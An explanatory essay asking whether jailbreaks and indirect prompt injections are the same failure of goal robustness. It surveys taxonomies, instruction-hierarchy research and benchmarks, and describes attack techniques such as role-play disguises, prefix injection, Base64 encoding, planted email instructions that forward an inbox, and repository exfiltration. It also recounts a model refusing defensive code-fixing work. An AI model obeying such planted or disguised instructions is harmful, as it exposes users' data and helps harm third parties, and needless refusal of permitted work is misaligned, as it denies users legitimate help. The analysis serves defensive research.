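# Are Jailbreaks and Indirect Prompt Injections the Same Failure of Goal Robustness?

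## What are a jailbreak and an indirect prompt injection?

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both usually consist of ordinary text, and neither requires tampering with the model itself. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content or take actions that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows them against the user's wishes.

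At a high level, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are alike in that someone writes text that makes a model depart from what its developers wanted. This suggests that both exploit the same weakness, a lack of goal robustness. Goal robustness is a system's tendency to keep pursuing the intended goal when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. If the weakness is the same, a fix for one attack should also help against the other. Otherwise, a developer could spend years hardening a model against jailbreaks without making its users' inboxes any safer from injections.

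### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its reply by predicting one token after another. A conversation has several participants, so software must first convert it into one sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a template joins all the messages and inserts special tokens that label each stretch of text with a role. The system role holds the application developer's instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, and the tool role holds anything a program fetched, such as search results, files and emails. The model's own earlier answers also have a label, as does its written reasoning in many recent models.

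These labels are just more tokens. Hofer and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture separates a developer's instruction from a sentence in a fetched email, and the same attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) processes both. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many security holes in language model applications to this lack of separation. It compares them to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers eventually got a way to send commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent.

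Putting untrusted text between delimiters and telling the model to treat everything inside as data does not reliably stop injections. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts going back to 2022, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes beating this defense on a summarizing prompt without touching the delimiters. He planted text written as if the summary were already finished, followed by a request for a poem. Developers have since trained models to rank roles by authority, which is called an instruction hierarchy, but the ranking is a learned tendency that an attacker can try to override.

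The problem grows when the model is an agent, which repeatedly reasons about the task, calls a tool and reads the result. Each result can bring in more text from strangers.

### Why models follow requests and refuse some of them

Models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them during training. After pre-training on internet text, a model only continues the text it receives. In the pipeline that NIST sketches, developers then fine-tune it on examples of ideal assistant responses, which teaches it to do what a request asks. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the first model towards answers that score well. The same stages teach refusal, because the examples include polite refusals and the raters mark down harmful help. The model ends up with a very broad disposition to follow instructions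 and a narrower one to decline certain kinds. Hofer and colleagues say that an instruction-tuned model is likely to follow instructions regardless of their source. Willison calls models gullible and says they have to stay that way, because following instructions makes them useful.

### Three attacks on one email assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can search, read and send its customer's email.

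In a jailbreak, a user gets an assistant to do something it would refuse if asked plainly. For example, a customer wants a message that will trick strangers into handing over their bank passwords. The assistant refuses his plain request, so he disguises it as a scene in a play, translates it into a language that the safety training barely covered, or works up to it over several innocent-looking turns, and the assistant writes the message. The attacker is the user, and the victims are people outside the conversation who will open the email. The request would hardly be more acceptable if it came from someone else, because the objection is to the thing requested. There are exceptions, such as when a security team wants a fake phishing message to train its staff, which a developer might allow.

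Now suppose a customer asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the assistant does it. This is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker never had access to the assistant and needed only the customer's email address. The customer did nothing wrong but is the one harmed, which NIST notes is true in many such attacks. The instruction itself is not objectionable. A user switching accounts might type it word for word, and a good assistant would comply. The developer also can't simply forbid the assistant to act on anything in an email, because users will reasonably ask it to do what a colleague's message requests.

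The remaining case is direct prompt injection, in which a user's message overrides the developer's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. In Willison's stock example, a user talks a translation app into answering like an eighteenth-century pirate. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but any harm falls on the developer, and there may be none. The same instruction would be fine coming from the developer. NIST lists more serious cases, in which users extract a confidential system prompt or manipulate an agent's tools to get at the systems behind it. Many experiments labeled "prompt injection" test this direct form with a harmless rule, because it is easy to detect when the rule is broken. Their results may not hold for indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in something like a stranger's email.

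Real attacks can combine a jailbreak with an indirect prompt injection. NIST describes an email that tells the assistant to send similar malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a worm. The attacker has no authority over the assistant, and the assistant should refuse this request even from the user, so the attacker has to overcome both reasons for refusing.

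### The dispute over names

People who work on these attacks disagree about what to call them, which makes the literature harder to read. Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, and in a March 2024 post he tried to separate it from jailbreaking. He says prompt injection requires an application to concatenate untrusted text with a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. He draws the distinction for practical reasons. A "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks may block a disguised request for a napalm recipe but let through an email asking for the latest sales figures. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) adds that developers who confuse the terms ignore prompt injection altogether, because they see a model that says embarrassing things as its vendor's problem.

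OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list for language model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP published a new edition on August 4, 2026, that ranked prompt injection first for the third year running.

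NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's position. An attack that the primary user makes through the prompt is a "direct prompting attack". These include jailbreaks, which aim to get around restrictions on output, and direct prompt injections. An indirect prompt injection requires control of a resource that the model will read. Willison (2024) complained in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”* that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection, which the 2025 glossary does not do.

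| Case | Willison | OWASP's 2025 list | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| User disguises a request for a phishing message | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection, of the jailbreaking kind | Jailbreak |
| User overrides the developer's email-only rule | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Direct prompt injection |
| Stranger's email asks for the inbox | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |

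None of these schemes cleanly separates jailbreaks from prompt injections. Most commercial chatbots put a system prompt before the user's words, so many jailbreaks also count as prompt injections under Willison's concatenation test. He acknowledges a lot of overlap. For instance, ChatGPT's image generator had many of its content rules in a system prompt, so a user who overrode them was both jailbreaking the model and injecting a prompt. NIST's glossary reserves "jailbreak" for the primary user, but its chapter on indirect injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques open to third parties. A more serious problem is that all three schemes classify attacks by external features, such as who wrote the text and where it entered. Two attacks can differ on every such feature and still exploit the same defect in the model, or share a name and exploit different defects.

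### How researchers score attacks

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of targeted behaviors, in which the attacker gets the intended result. Rates for different attacks often aren't comparable because the result being measured differs. In a jailbreak test, the result is text, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether it contains the forbidden help. For indirect injections against agents, the result is an action. Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo, a test suite that simulates email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. After each run, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, the email was sent. The attack therefore succeeds only if the model makes the right tool call with the right arguments, and merely saying it will comply does not count.

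The number of tries also matters. The strongest attack in that study was an automated search in which one model drafts and refines injections for another. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, it had a success rate of about 5%. The rate was 30% when success meant that at least one of four independent attempts worked. Four tries at 5% each could give 20% at most, so the two figures evidently don't count quite the same runs. The success rate over several attempts matters more to an attacker who can send a hundred emails.

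A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist either jailbreaks or indirect injections, because an attacker can revise the attack in response to the defense. This is called an adaptive attack. Willison summarizes an October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to protect against indirect injections, let through 28% of fixed attacks and 99% of adaptive ones. For circuit breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, the rates were 8% and 100%.

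### Cases outside the laboratory

Indirect injections against real products are easy to find. In June 2025 Willison listed three that researchers had reported within a few weeks, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official MCP server, a connector that lets a model work with code repositories. In the GitHub case, one tool provided everything the attack needed. Anyone can file an issue, which is a bug report or request, on a public repository. A model using the connector could read that issue, read the user's private repositories, and then open a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that exposed what it had found. Vendors promptly fixed nearly all of the earlier cases on Willison's list, usually by closing the route through which the data left. That protects the user, but the model is still as likely to follow the planted instruction as before. Actual thefts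 seem rarer than demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP kept prompt injection at the top of its 2026 list despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents.

A fairly clear example of a jailbreak comes from August 2026. AI companies hide their models' raw reasoning and return it to customers only in encrypted form. Willison (2026), in *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, describes researchers who took an encrypted block from a strong model, fed it to a weaker model of the same family, and jailbroke the weaker model into writing out the contents in plain text. The attack harmed the companies themselves by exposing reasoning they had hidden. It worked on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report.

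The most consequential jailbreak is also the most doubtful example of one. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by cutting off every customer. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said it understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said that testers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. With some manual work, the testers then turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

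This appears to fit the definition, since a user reworded a refused request and got the work done. Moussouris argued that it was not a bypass, because programmers make defensive requests like these every day. Her objection depends on what the refusal was for. If Anthropic meant to stop people from finding vulnerabilities at all, the testers bypassed the rule, but if it meant to stop attacks on other people's software, the model may have been wrong to refuse the first time.

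## What would make them the same failure of goal robustness?

To decide whether jailbreaks and injections are the same failure of goal robustness, we need a definition of that failure and a standard for calling two failures the same.

### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

The idea of goal robustness comes from research on agents that play simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had always earned the reward, and it was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin. The researchers first called this an "objective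 robustness failure" and later settled on "goal misgeneralization".

Langosco and colleagues use a formal test to separate goal misgeneralization from loss of ability. Let τ be the record of what an agent saw and did. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability of that record if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is a mechanical routine with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the test put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% for an agent that kept walking to the goal's old location and at about 7% for one that got stuck. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it can't be run on a chatbot.

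*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that covers any learning system. A model's goal has misgeneralized if, in a new setting, the model is still capable of the intended task but its behavior fits some other goal instead of the intended one. "Capable" means that a little prompting or fine-tuning would get the model to do the task. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. In the paper's main example, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them.

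Both attacks on language models fit this definition. A jailbroken model writes a fluent phishing message, and a hijacked email assistant calls the right tool with the right address. Both models were also able to do what their developers intended, since the first refuses the plain request and the second finishes the user's task when the inbox contains no injected instructions. An input that made a model produce gibberish would instead cause a loss of ability. The difference matters because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* warns, work that normally improves generalization can be useless or harmful for failures of goal robustness, since the model may just pursue the wrong goal more competently.

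Goal misgeneralization, however, presupposes correct feedback during training. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store when a user asked. They suspect it saw few harmful questions in training, so "give an informative answer" fitted the training data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the model learned what the feedback taught it, and the feedback was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. Anyone who explains a jailbreak or an injection as goal misgeneralization faces the same uncertainty about what the training rewarded.

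Even if both attacks belong in this category, they need not be the same failure. Langosco and colleagues also trained one agent that hoarded keys when it should have been opening chests, and another that learned to seek a yellow line and then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Both agents show goal misgeneralization, but their failures have little else in common.

### Four senses of "the same failure"

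People who call jailbreaks and injections the same failure could mean at least four things, and each makes a different prediction.

| What the attacks share | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The norm they break | One rule condemns both attacks, without a special clause for each |
| Their cause in training | Changing one feature of the training makes both attacks easier or harder |
| Their mechanism inside the model | Changing one internal state alters the response to both |
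| Their remedy | A defense against one attack also works against the other |

Video game experiments show that different failures can have the same remedy. More varied training helped both an agent that had learned to go right and one that had learned to collect shields. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the first agent, which played CoinRun. The second kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, and Shah and colleagues fixed this with longer training episodes.

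A shared cause doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. The same training left two components of the CoinRun agent with different wrong goals. One component chose actions, and the other, the critic, estimated how promising each position was. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall.

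A shared remedy also counts as evidence of a shared failure only if the model stays useful. A model that refused every request would resist both jailbreaks and injections, but this would show nothing about why it had been vulnerable to them.

### What the model should ignore

One can compare the broken norms by asking what should have made no difference to the model's response. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, treat jailbreaks this way. They pair a plain harmful request, which the model already refuses, with a disguised version, and train the model to respond to both alike. In one pair, the plain request is for a phishing script, and the disguised one is for a film scene in which a scammer talks a victim out of their banking details. If q is a request, w is a disguise and R is the model's response,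 a model that resists jailbreaks satisfies:

R(w(q)) = R(q)

Han and colleagues did not test injections, but the same notation works for them. Let u be the user's request, d the data that the model reads to carry it out, and i an instruction that a third party has hidden in the data. A model that resists indirect prompt injections satisfies:

R(u, d + i) = R(u, d)

Both attacks are therefore failures of invariance, meaning that the response changed because of something that should not have affected it. This similarity is weak, because other kinds of failure also fit the description. Han and colleagues say the same of sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question because the user has stated a wrong one. The agent that got stuck when its view was upside down also failed an invariance, but it did so because it lacked ability.

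The two equations also require insensitivity to different things. To resist a jailbreak, a model must ignore how a request is packaged and respond to the request itself, whoever sent it. Resisting an injection instead requires sensitivity to source, since the model must disregard even a plain, acceptable request because of where it came from. If the user moved the same line from the email into their own message, the model should usually act on it, so R(u + i, d) should differ from R(u, d + i).

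A model could resist jailbreaks without resisting indirect prompt injections, or the reverse. One model might recognize a phishing request in any disguise but add a link to its answer whenever a web page contains an instruction to do so. Another might ignore every command in an email, yet write a phishing script if its user calls it a screenplay.

Neither equation holds literally. A user who wants a harmless question answered as a film scene should get one, so the jailbreak equation can only concern whether the model provides the forbidden help. Someone also has to decide whether the added words are a disguise or a relevant fact about the situation, as in the dispute over whether asking Claude Fable 5 to fix code was a jailbreak.

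The injection equation is also too strict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a training example for direct prompt injection in which the developer has told the model to identify the main verbs in some sentences. The sentences are a fake update telling the model to become a greeting bot. The correct answer is "are, output", and both verbs come from the planted instruction. The model has to read the instruction and use it as data without letting it change the task.

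### The instruction hierarchy and its two gaps

The best candidate for a single norm that covers both attacks is the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, who work at OpenAI, state it precisely. They rank the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. The model starts with B, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranking. Each role's instructions define a set C of responses that would satisfy them, and the model updates B as follows:

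- If B and C have any responses in common, keep only those responses.
- If they have none in common, leave B as it was and ignore the conflicting instruction.

Suppose a developer wants all answers in Spanish and a user asks for a 20-line poem. The allowed responses are 20-line poems in Spanish. If the user also insists on English, no response satisfies both parties, and the model answers in Spanish. Taken literally, the formula would also discard the user's request for a poem, because it treats all of a role's instructions as one set. Guo and colleagues presumably intend the formula to be applied to one instruction at a time, since they describe the model as ignoring only the conflicting ones.

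The rule doesn't cover some jailbreaks. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email, and neither the system message nor the developer's message mentions phishing. No higher-priority instruction rules out the email, so under the rule the model should write it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any previous instruction. The rule forbids the email only if the safety policy counts as a top-level instruction.

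Developers can arrange this by writing a safety policy into the system prompt, as Guo and colleagues suggest, or by training the model on a policy that outranks the user even when its text isn't in the input. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* takes this broader view, in which every policy and instruction has an authority level.

This closes the gap in principle, but the model still has to identify the film scene as a phishing script. If it doesn't, it will treat the request as compatible with the policy and comply, however highly the policy ranks. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their own training data because a simple program can't grade them objectively. A program can check whether a model has kept a PIN secret, but judging whether a screenplay would help a scammer is much harder.

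An injection may not conflict with the higher-ranked instruction, in which case that instruction has nothing to override. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the news, and one of the web pages asks the model to include a link to a particular site. An automated attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained produced similar requests. A summary with a link is still a summary, so under the rule the model should add the link. More serious injections can get through the same way, because a request to summarize the morning's mail doesn't literally rule out also forwarding the inbox to a stranger.

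The rule therefore needs an extra premise, that data carries no authority. In the formula, this means that text from a web page should never narrow the set of responses, even when it easily could. OpenAI adopted this premise early, in its 2024 rules. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, they require models by default to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions". Wallace and colleagues likewise assume that any instruction the model encounters while browsing or using a tool is "misaligned", their term for one it should not follow.

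They present this as an assumption of their current version, but it is too strict. Their examples of acceptable instructions include a line on a website inviting the reader to click for a basketball score. Users also delegate, for instance by telling an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email asks. One can keep the assumption by saying that the authority still comes from the user and the email only supplies the details. But the model then has to work out how much the user meant to delegate, which comparing sets of responses won't reveal.

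Sharing a norm is the only one of the four senses that can be tested by analysis alone, and jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections only partly meet it, because the hierarchy needs an added clause about content to cover jailbreaks and another about source to cover injections.

### Authority and harm

These two clauses correspond to separate questions about any request: whether its source has authority over the model, and whether the request would be harmful even if a principal made it. A principal is a party whose instructions the model is meant to follow, such as the developer or the user.

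| | Acceptable if a principal asks | Harmful whoever asks |
|---|---|---|
| Source has authority | A user asks who won last night's basketball game. The model should answer. | A user asks for a phishing email. The model should refuse, and a jailbreak aims to change that. |
| Source has no authority | A web page asks the model to add a link. The model should ignore it, and an injection aims to change that. | A web page asks the model to send phishing emails to the user's contacts. The model has both reasons not to. |

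The theft of an inbox is the same kind of failure as the unwanted link. It does far more damage, but either request would be acceptable if it came from the user.

Direct prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into the table, because authority comes in degrees. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a user tells a car dealer's chatbot that it is now a gardening helper. The user has authority over the model, but not enough to override the dealer. An experiment on such conflicts tests whether a model ranks its principals correctly. A model could rank them correctly and still write phishing emails or obey instructions in web pages.

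The table also shows which experiments can tell the two failures apart. If a model refuses to send phishing emails when text on a web page tells it to, it may have recognized that the page has no authority, or it may have refused because the request was harmful, as it would if its user had asked. A test made up of such requests would make ordinary refusal training look like a defense against injections. Harmful requests from users and harmless requests from web pages give clearer evidence, because in each case the model has only one reason not to comply.

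### One failure or two?

Wallace and colleagues make the boldest case for a single failure. They argue that jailbreaks, both kinds of prompt injection and system prompt extraction all stem from a lack of "instruction privileges". They compare a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems fixed this by giving programs different privileges, and the instruction hierarchy is meant to do the same for text. In their abstract they are more cautious, calling the missing privileges "one of the primary vulnerabilities" behind these attacks.

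The comparison suits injections well, since the model treats a stranger's email like an order from the user. It suits jailbreaks less well, because a user who wants a phishing email is entitled to give the model orders, and the problem is the content of this one. Missing privileges explain the jailbreak only if the model's safety training works like a privileged instruction that the user has overridden. Wallace and colleagues have some evidence for a link, because their hierarchy training included no jailbreaks and still made models more resistant to them. This is better evidence that the attacks share a remedy than that they share a mechanism, because the trained models also refused some harmless requests, and a general reluctance to comply would help against jailbreaks too.

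Other researchers treat the attacks as separate. Hofer and colleagues say that people often conflate them even though the attackers have different objectives. In their account, a jailbreak gets around safety training to obtain prohibited content, while a prompt injection exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) distinguishes the attacks by what the attacker exploits: the model's refusal guardrails in a jailbreak, and the ambiguity of its context in an indirect injection.

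Nellessen and Kachman add an attack in which one AI agent persuades another to misuse its tools. The target recognizes the attacker as an outsider but has to communicate with it to do its job. The attacker succeeds without hiding instructions in data, so even two categories may be too few.

Neither paper tests its division. Attackers with different objectives may still exploit the same weakness. Hofer and colleagues adapted two automated methods for finding jailbreaks to indirect injections, and the better one hijacked the small open model Qwen3-4B in 45% of attempts. This doesn't show that the two attacks share a weakness either, because an automated search will exploit whatever weakness it finds.

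Wallace and colleagues are making a claim about mechanism, while Hofer and colleagues are describing what attackers want, so their positions conflict less than they seem to and could both be right. For example, a model might rely on one internal estimate of whose wishes count, both when it refuses a user and when it ignores instructions in an email. The two attacks would then break different norms by corrupting the same estimate. The main question is whether trained refusal works inside the model like an instruction from a higher authority, and no definition can settle that.

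### How OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including how they should treat users and third-party text. OpenAI's Model Spec is built on a ranking called the chain of command. The first version left some rules outside the ranking. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that the February 2025 version brought them all inside it, in the order platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Wallace and colleagues favor this unified approach, with safety rules at the top and web pages at the bottom.

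An instruction's content still matters separately from its source. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. A model can't apply that exception by looking at who is speaking.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced the current version of the Model Spec, which is reorganized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In this version, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

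Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The old list of risks was misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new list combines the first two as the model's own failures, and separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers. OpenAI therefore treats injections and jailbreaks as different risks but handles both with the same chain of command. Mowshowitz accepts that split but regrets that the list no longer separates misaligned goals from execution errors, which is roughly the distinction Langosco and colleagues drew between goal failures and ability failures.

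*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the difference between people who can instruct the model and people whom its actions may affect. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on what its principals want. Even operators and users cannot unlock what Anthropic's hard constraints forbid.

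Claude should give weight to the interests of third parties, even though it doesn't have to follow their instructions. In a typical jailbreak, the third party is the person who would be harmed, such as the recipient of a phishing email, and the model should protect them from its own user. In an indirect injection, the third party is the attacker, and the model should protect its user from them.

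## Do competing objectives and mismatched generalization explain both?

OpenAI and Anthropic can write down how a model should treat its users and third-party text, but whether the model behaves that way depends on its training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a prominent account of what goes wrong in training, but it covers only jailbreaks.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and a jailbreak sets safety against one of the other goals. The second is mismatched generalization. The model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, while its safety training is much narrower, so a jailbreak can use an input that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover.

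### The evidence from jailbreaks

The prefix injection attack illustrates competing objectives. The user makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeable opening. Training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions, and writing an opening is harmless, so the model writes it. Refusals rarely follow such openings in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer.

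Wei and colleagues tried this on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered seven of them (22%), compared with two (6%) when the required opening was just "Hello!" and one (3%) when the requests were plain. Claude v1.3 refused every request with either opening.

Their example of mismatched generalization uses Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Models learn Base64 from internet text, but safety training probably includes few refusals of encoded requests. The attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of requests to Claude. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded text. It was no safer overall, since one role-play attack worked on it 97% of the time.

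Combining simple attacks worked best. The strongest combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests and Claude to answer 81%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role play, and all the role-play attacks on it failed, but that training did not protect it from other attacks. These models are long out of date, so the results are useful mainly for testing the explanations.

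These results are only suggestive as a test of the two explanations, since Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training and claim only "indirect confirmation". The Base64 result also doesn't separate the two explanations well. On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked for 9% of requests, encoding only the answer for 6%, and encoding both for 34%. If unfamiliar input fully explained the attack's success, encoding the request alone should have worked about as well as encoding both. The researchers suggest that a partly written answer steers the model away from refusing, as an agreeable opening does. Their main example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to involve competing objectives too.

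### Which goals compete in an injection?

When a web page contains an instruction to add a link to the model's summary, the request is harmless, so safety isn't one of the competing goals. The competing goals are both forms of instruction following: obeying any instruction in the input and doing what the user wants.

Training probably never treated obeying the user and obeying whatever looks like an instruction as separate objectives. When the only instruction in a training example comes from the user, both produce the same answer and earn the same reward. The CoinRun agent faced a similar ambiguity when the coin was always at the right end of the level. On this account, the model learned one goal that was too broad, which becomes visible when an injected instruction comes from someone other than the user. This is goal misgeneralization rather than a competition between safety and helpfulness.

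*Silent Egress* (2026) argues, but does not test, that a perfect instruction follower would carry out injected instructions exactly as written. This is true only if the goal is to follow every instruction. A model that perfectly followed its user's instructions would ignore the injected ones.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether indirect injection was overcoming a rule at all. GPT-4o had to summarize a web page while holding a fake secret, and its prompt included a rule against sending the secret to untrusted sites. Open requests for the secret always failed, but requests that presented the leak as a routine technical step worked 31.9% of the time. Without the rule, they worked 38.1% of the time, a difference well within the variation between identical runs. The paper concludes that the model was confusing data with instructions, and that the attack did not have to overcome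 a refusal.

That conclusion seems broadly right, with two reservations. The open requests still failed after the rule was deleted, so the model may have had some caution from training that didn't depend on the rule. A broader rule against disclosing the secret in any form also cut the success rate to zero, so the model may not have treated the original rule as relevant to the request on the page.

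Often the model doesn't have to choose between the user and the attacker. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested indirect injections on 19 models that worked through a command line, with instructions planted in files and program output. GPT-5 did what the attacker wanted in 26.3% of runs, yet it finished the user's task in 94.3% of them. Judging by its records, it often seemed to treat the planted instruction as a step the task required. About four-fifths of the attacks failed, but no model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time. Models evidently avoid most injections without the explicit refusal that jailbreaks try to defeat, perhaps sometimes by never acting on the text.

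### BIPIA and its two diagnoses

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, proposed causes specific to injections. They built BIPIA, a benchmark whose five tasks are answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarizing news. They wrote 250 malicious instructions and placed each at the start, middle or end of the material. Some instructions distracted the model from its task, while others promoted a scam or tampered with a user's files. All 25 models they tested were vulnerable to some degree, and the attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average.

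Yi and colleagues attribute the success of indirect prompt injections to two causes. Models can't reliably tell information from instructions, and they lack the awareness that they should not carry out instructions in outside material. Yi and colleagues don't mention safety training in either case. The two problems are different because a model might fail to detect where a web page ends, or it might detect this correctly and still follow the instructions on the page.

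The researchers call this a conjecture, and they tested it by building a remedy for each cause. One helps the model recognize where outside text begins and ends, and the other reminds it not to obey instructions in that text. Removing either remedy made attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo more successful, and removing the boundary remedy had the larger effect. A version that used fine-tuning cut the attack success rate against Vicuna-7B, a small model, from 12.4% to 0.5%.

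A remedy that works is only modest evidence for the diagnosis behind it. In the fine-tuned version, removing "boundary awareness" meant removing both the special markers around outside text and all the training on attacks. That training could have taught the model to recognize the boundary, to ignore what was inside it, or both. The conjecture has nonetheless come to be cited as a finding. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), for example, says the BIPIA study identified the two causes.

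### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Both explanations suggest that better models won't automatically be safer. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model still has to trade safety against its other objectives, and that each new ability creates inputs that safety training must cover. BIPIA seemed to find a similar pattern for injections on text tasks, where attack success across the 25 models had a correlation of 0.66 with their user ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. GPT-4 was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 31%. On code tasks there was no correlation.

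A weak model may resist an injection only because it can't carry out the instruction. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a fairer measure, the separation score, which tests a model with an unrelated instruction placed either where instructions belong or in the data. A model scores well only if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

Within some families of open models, the pattern has persisted:

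- *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models without special defenses and found that the strongest had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. Defensive fine-tuning lowered the rate for all three.
- *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort documents by relevance. Larger models were usually easier to manipulate, but the trend was much less regular for Qwen3 than for Gemma 3, and one attack worked 99.9% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model.
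- *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that success against Qwen2.5 models rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion, though the larger model ran in a compressed form. A Llama model that was equally good at the ordinary task had a rate of only 27.1%.

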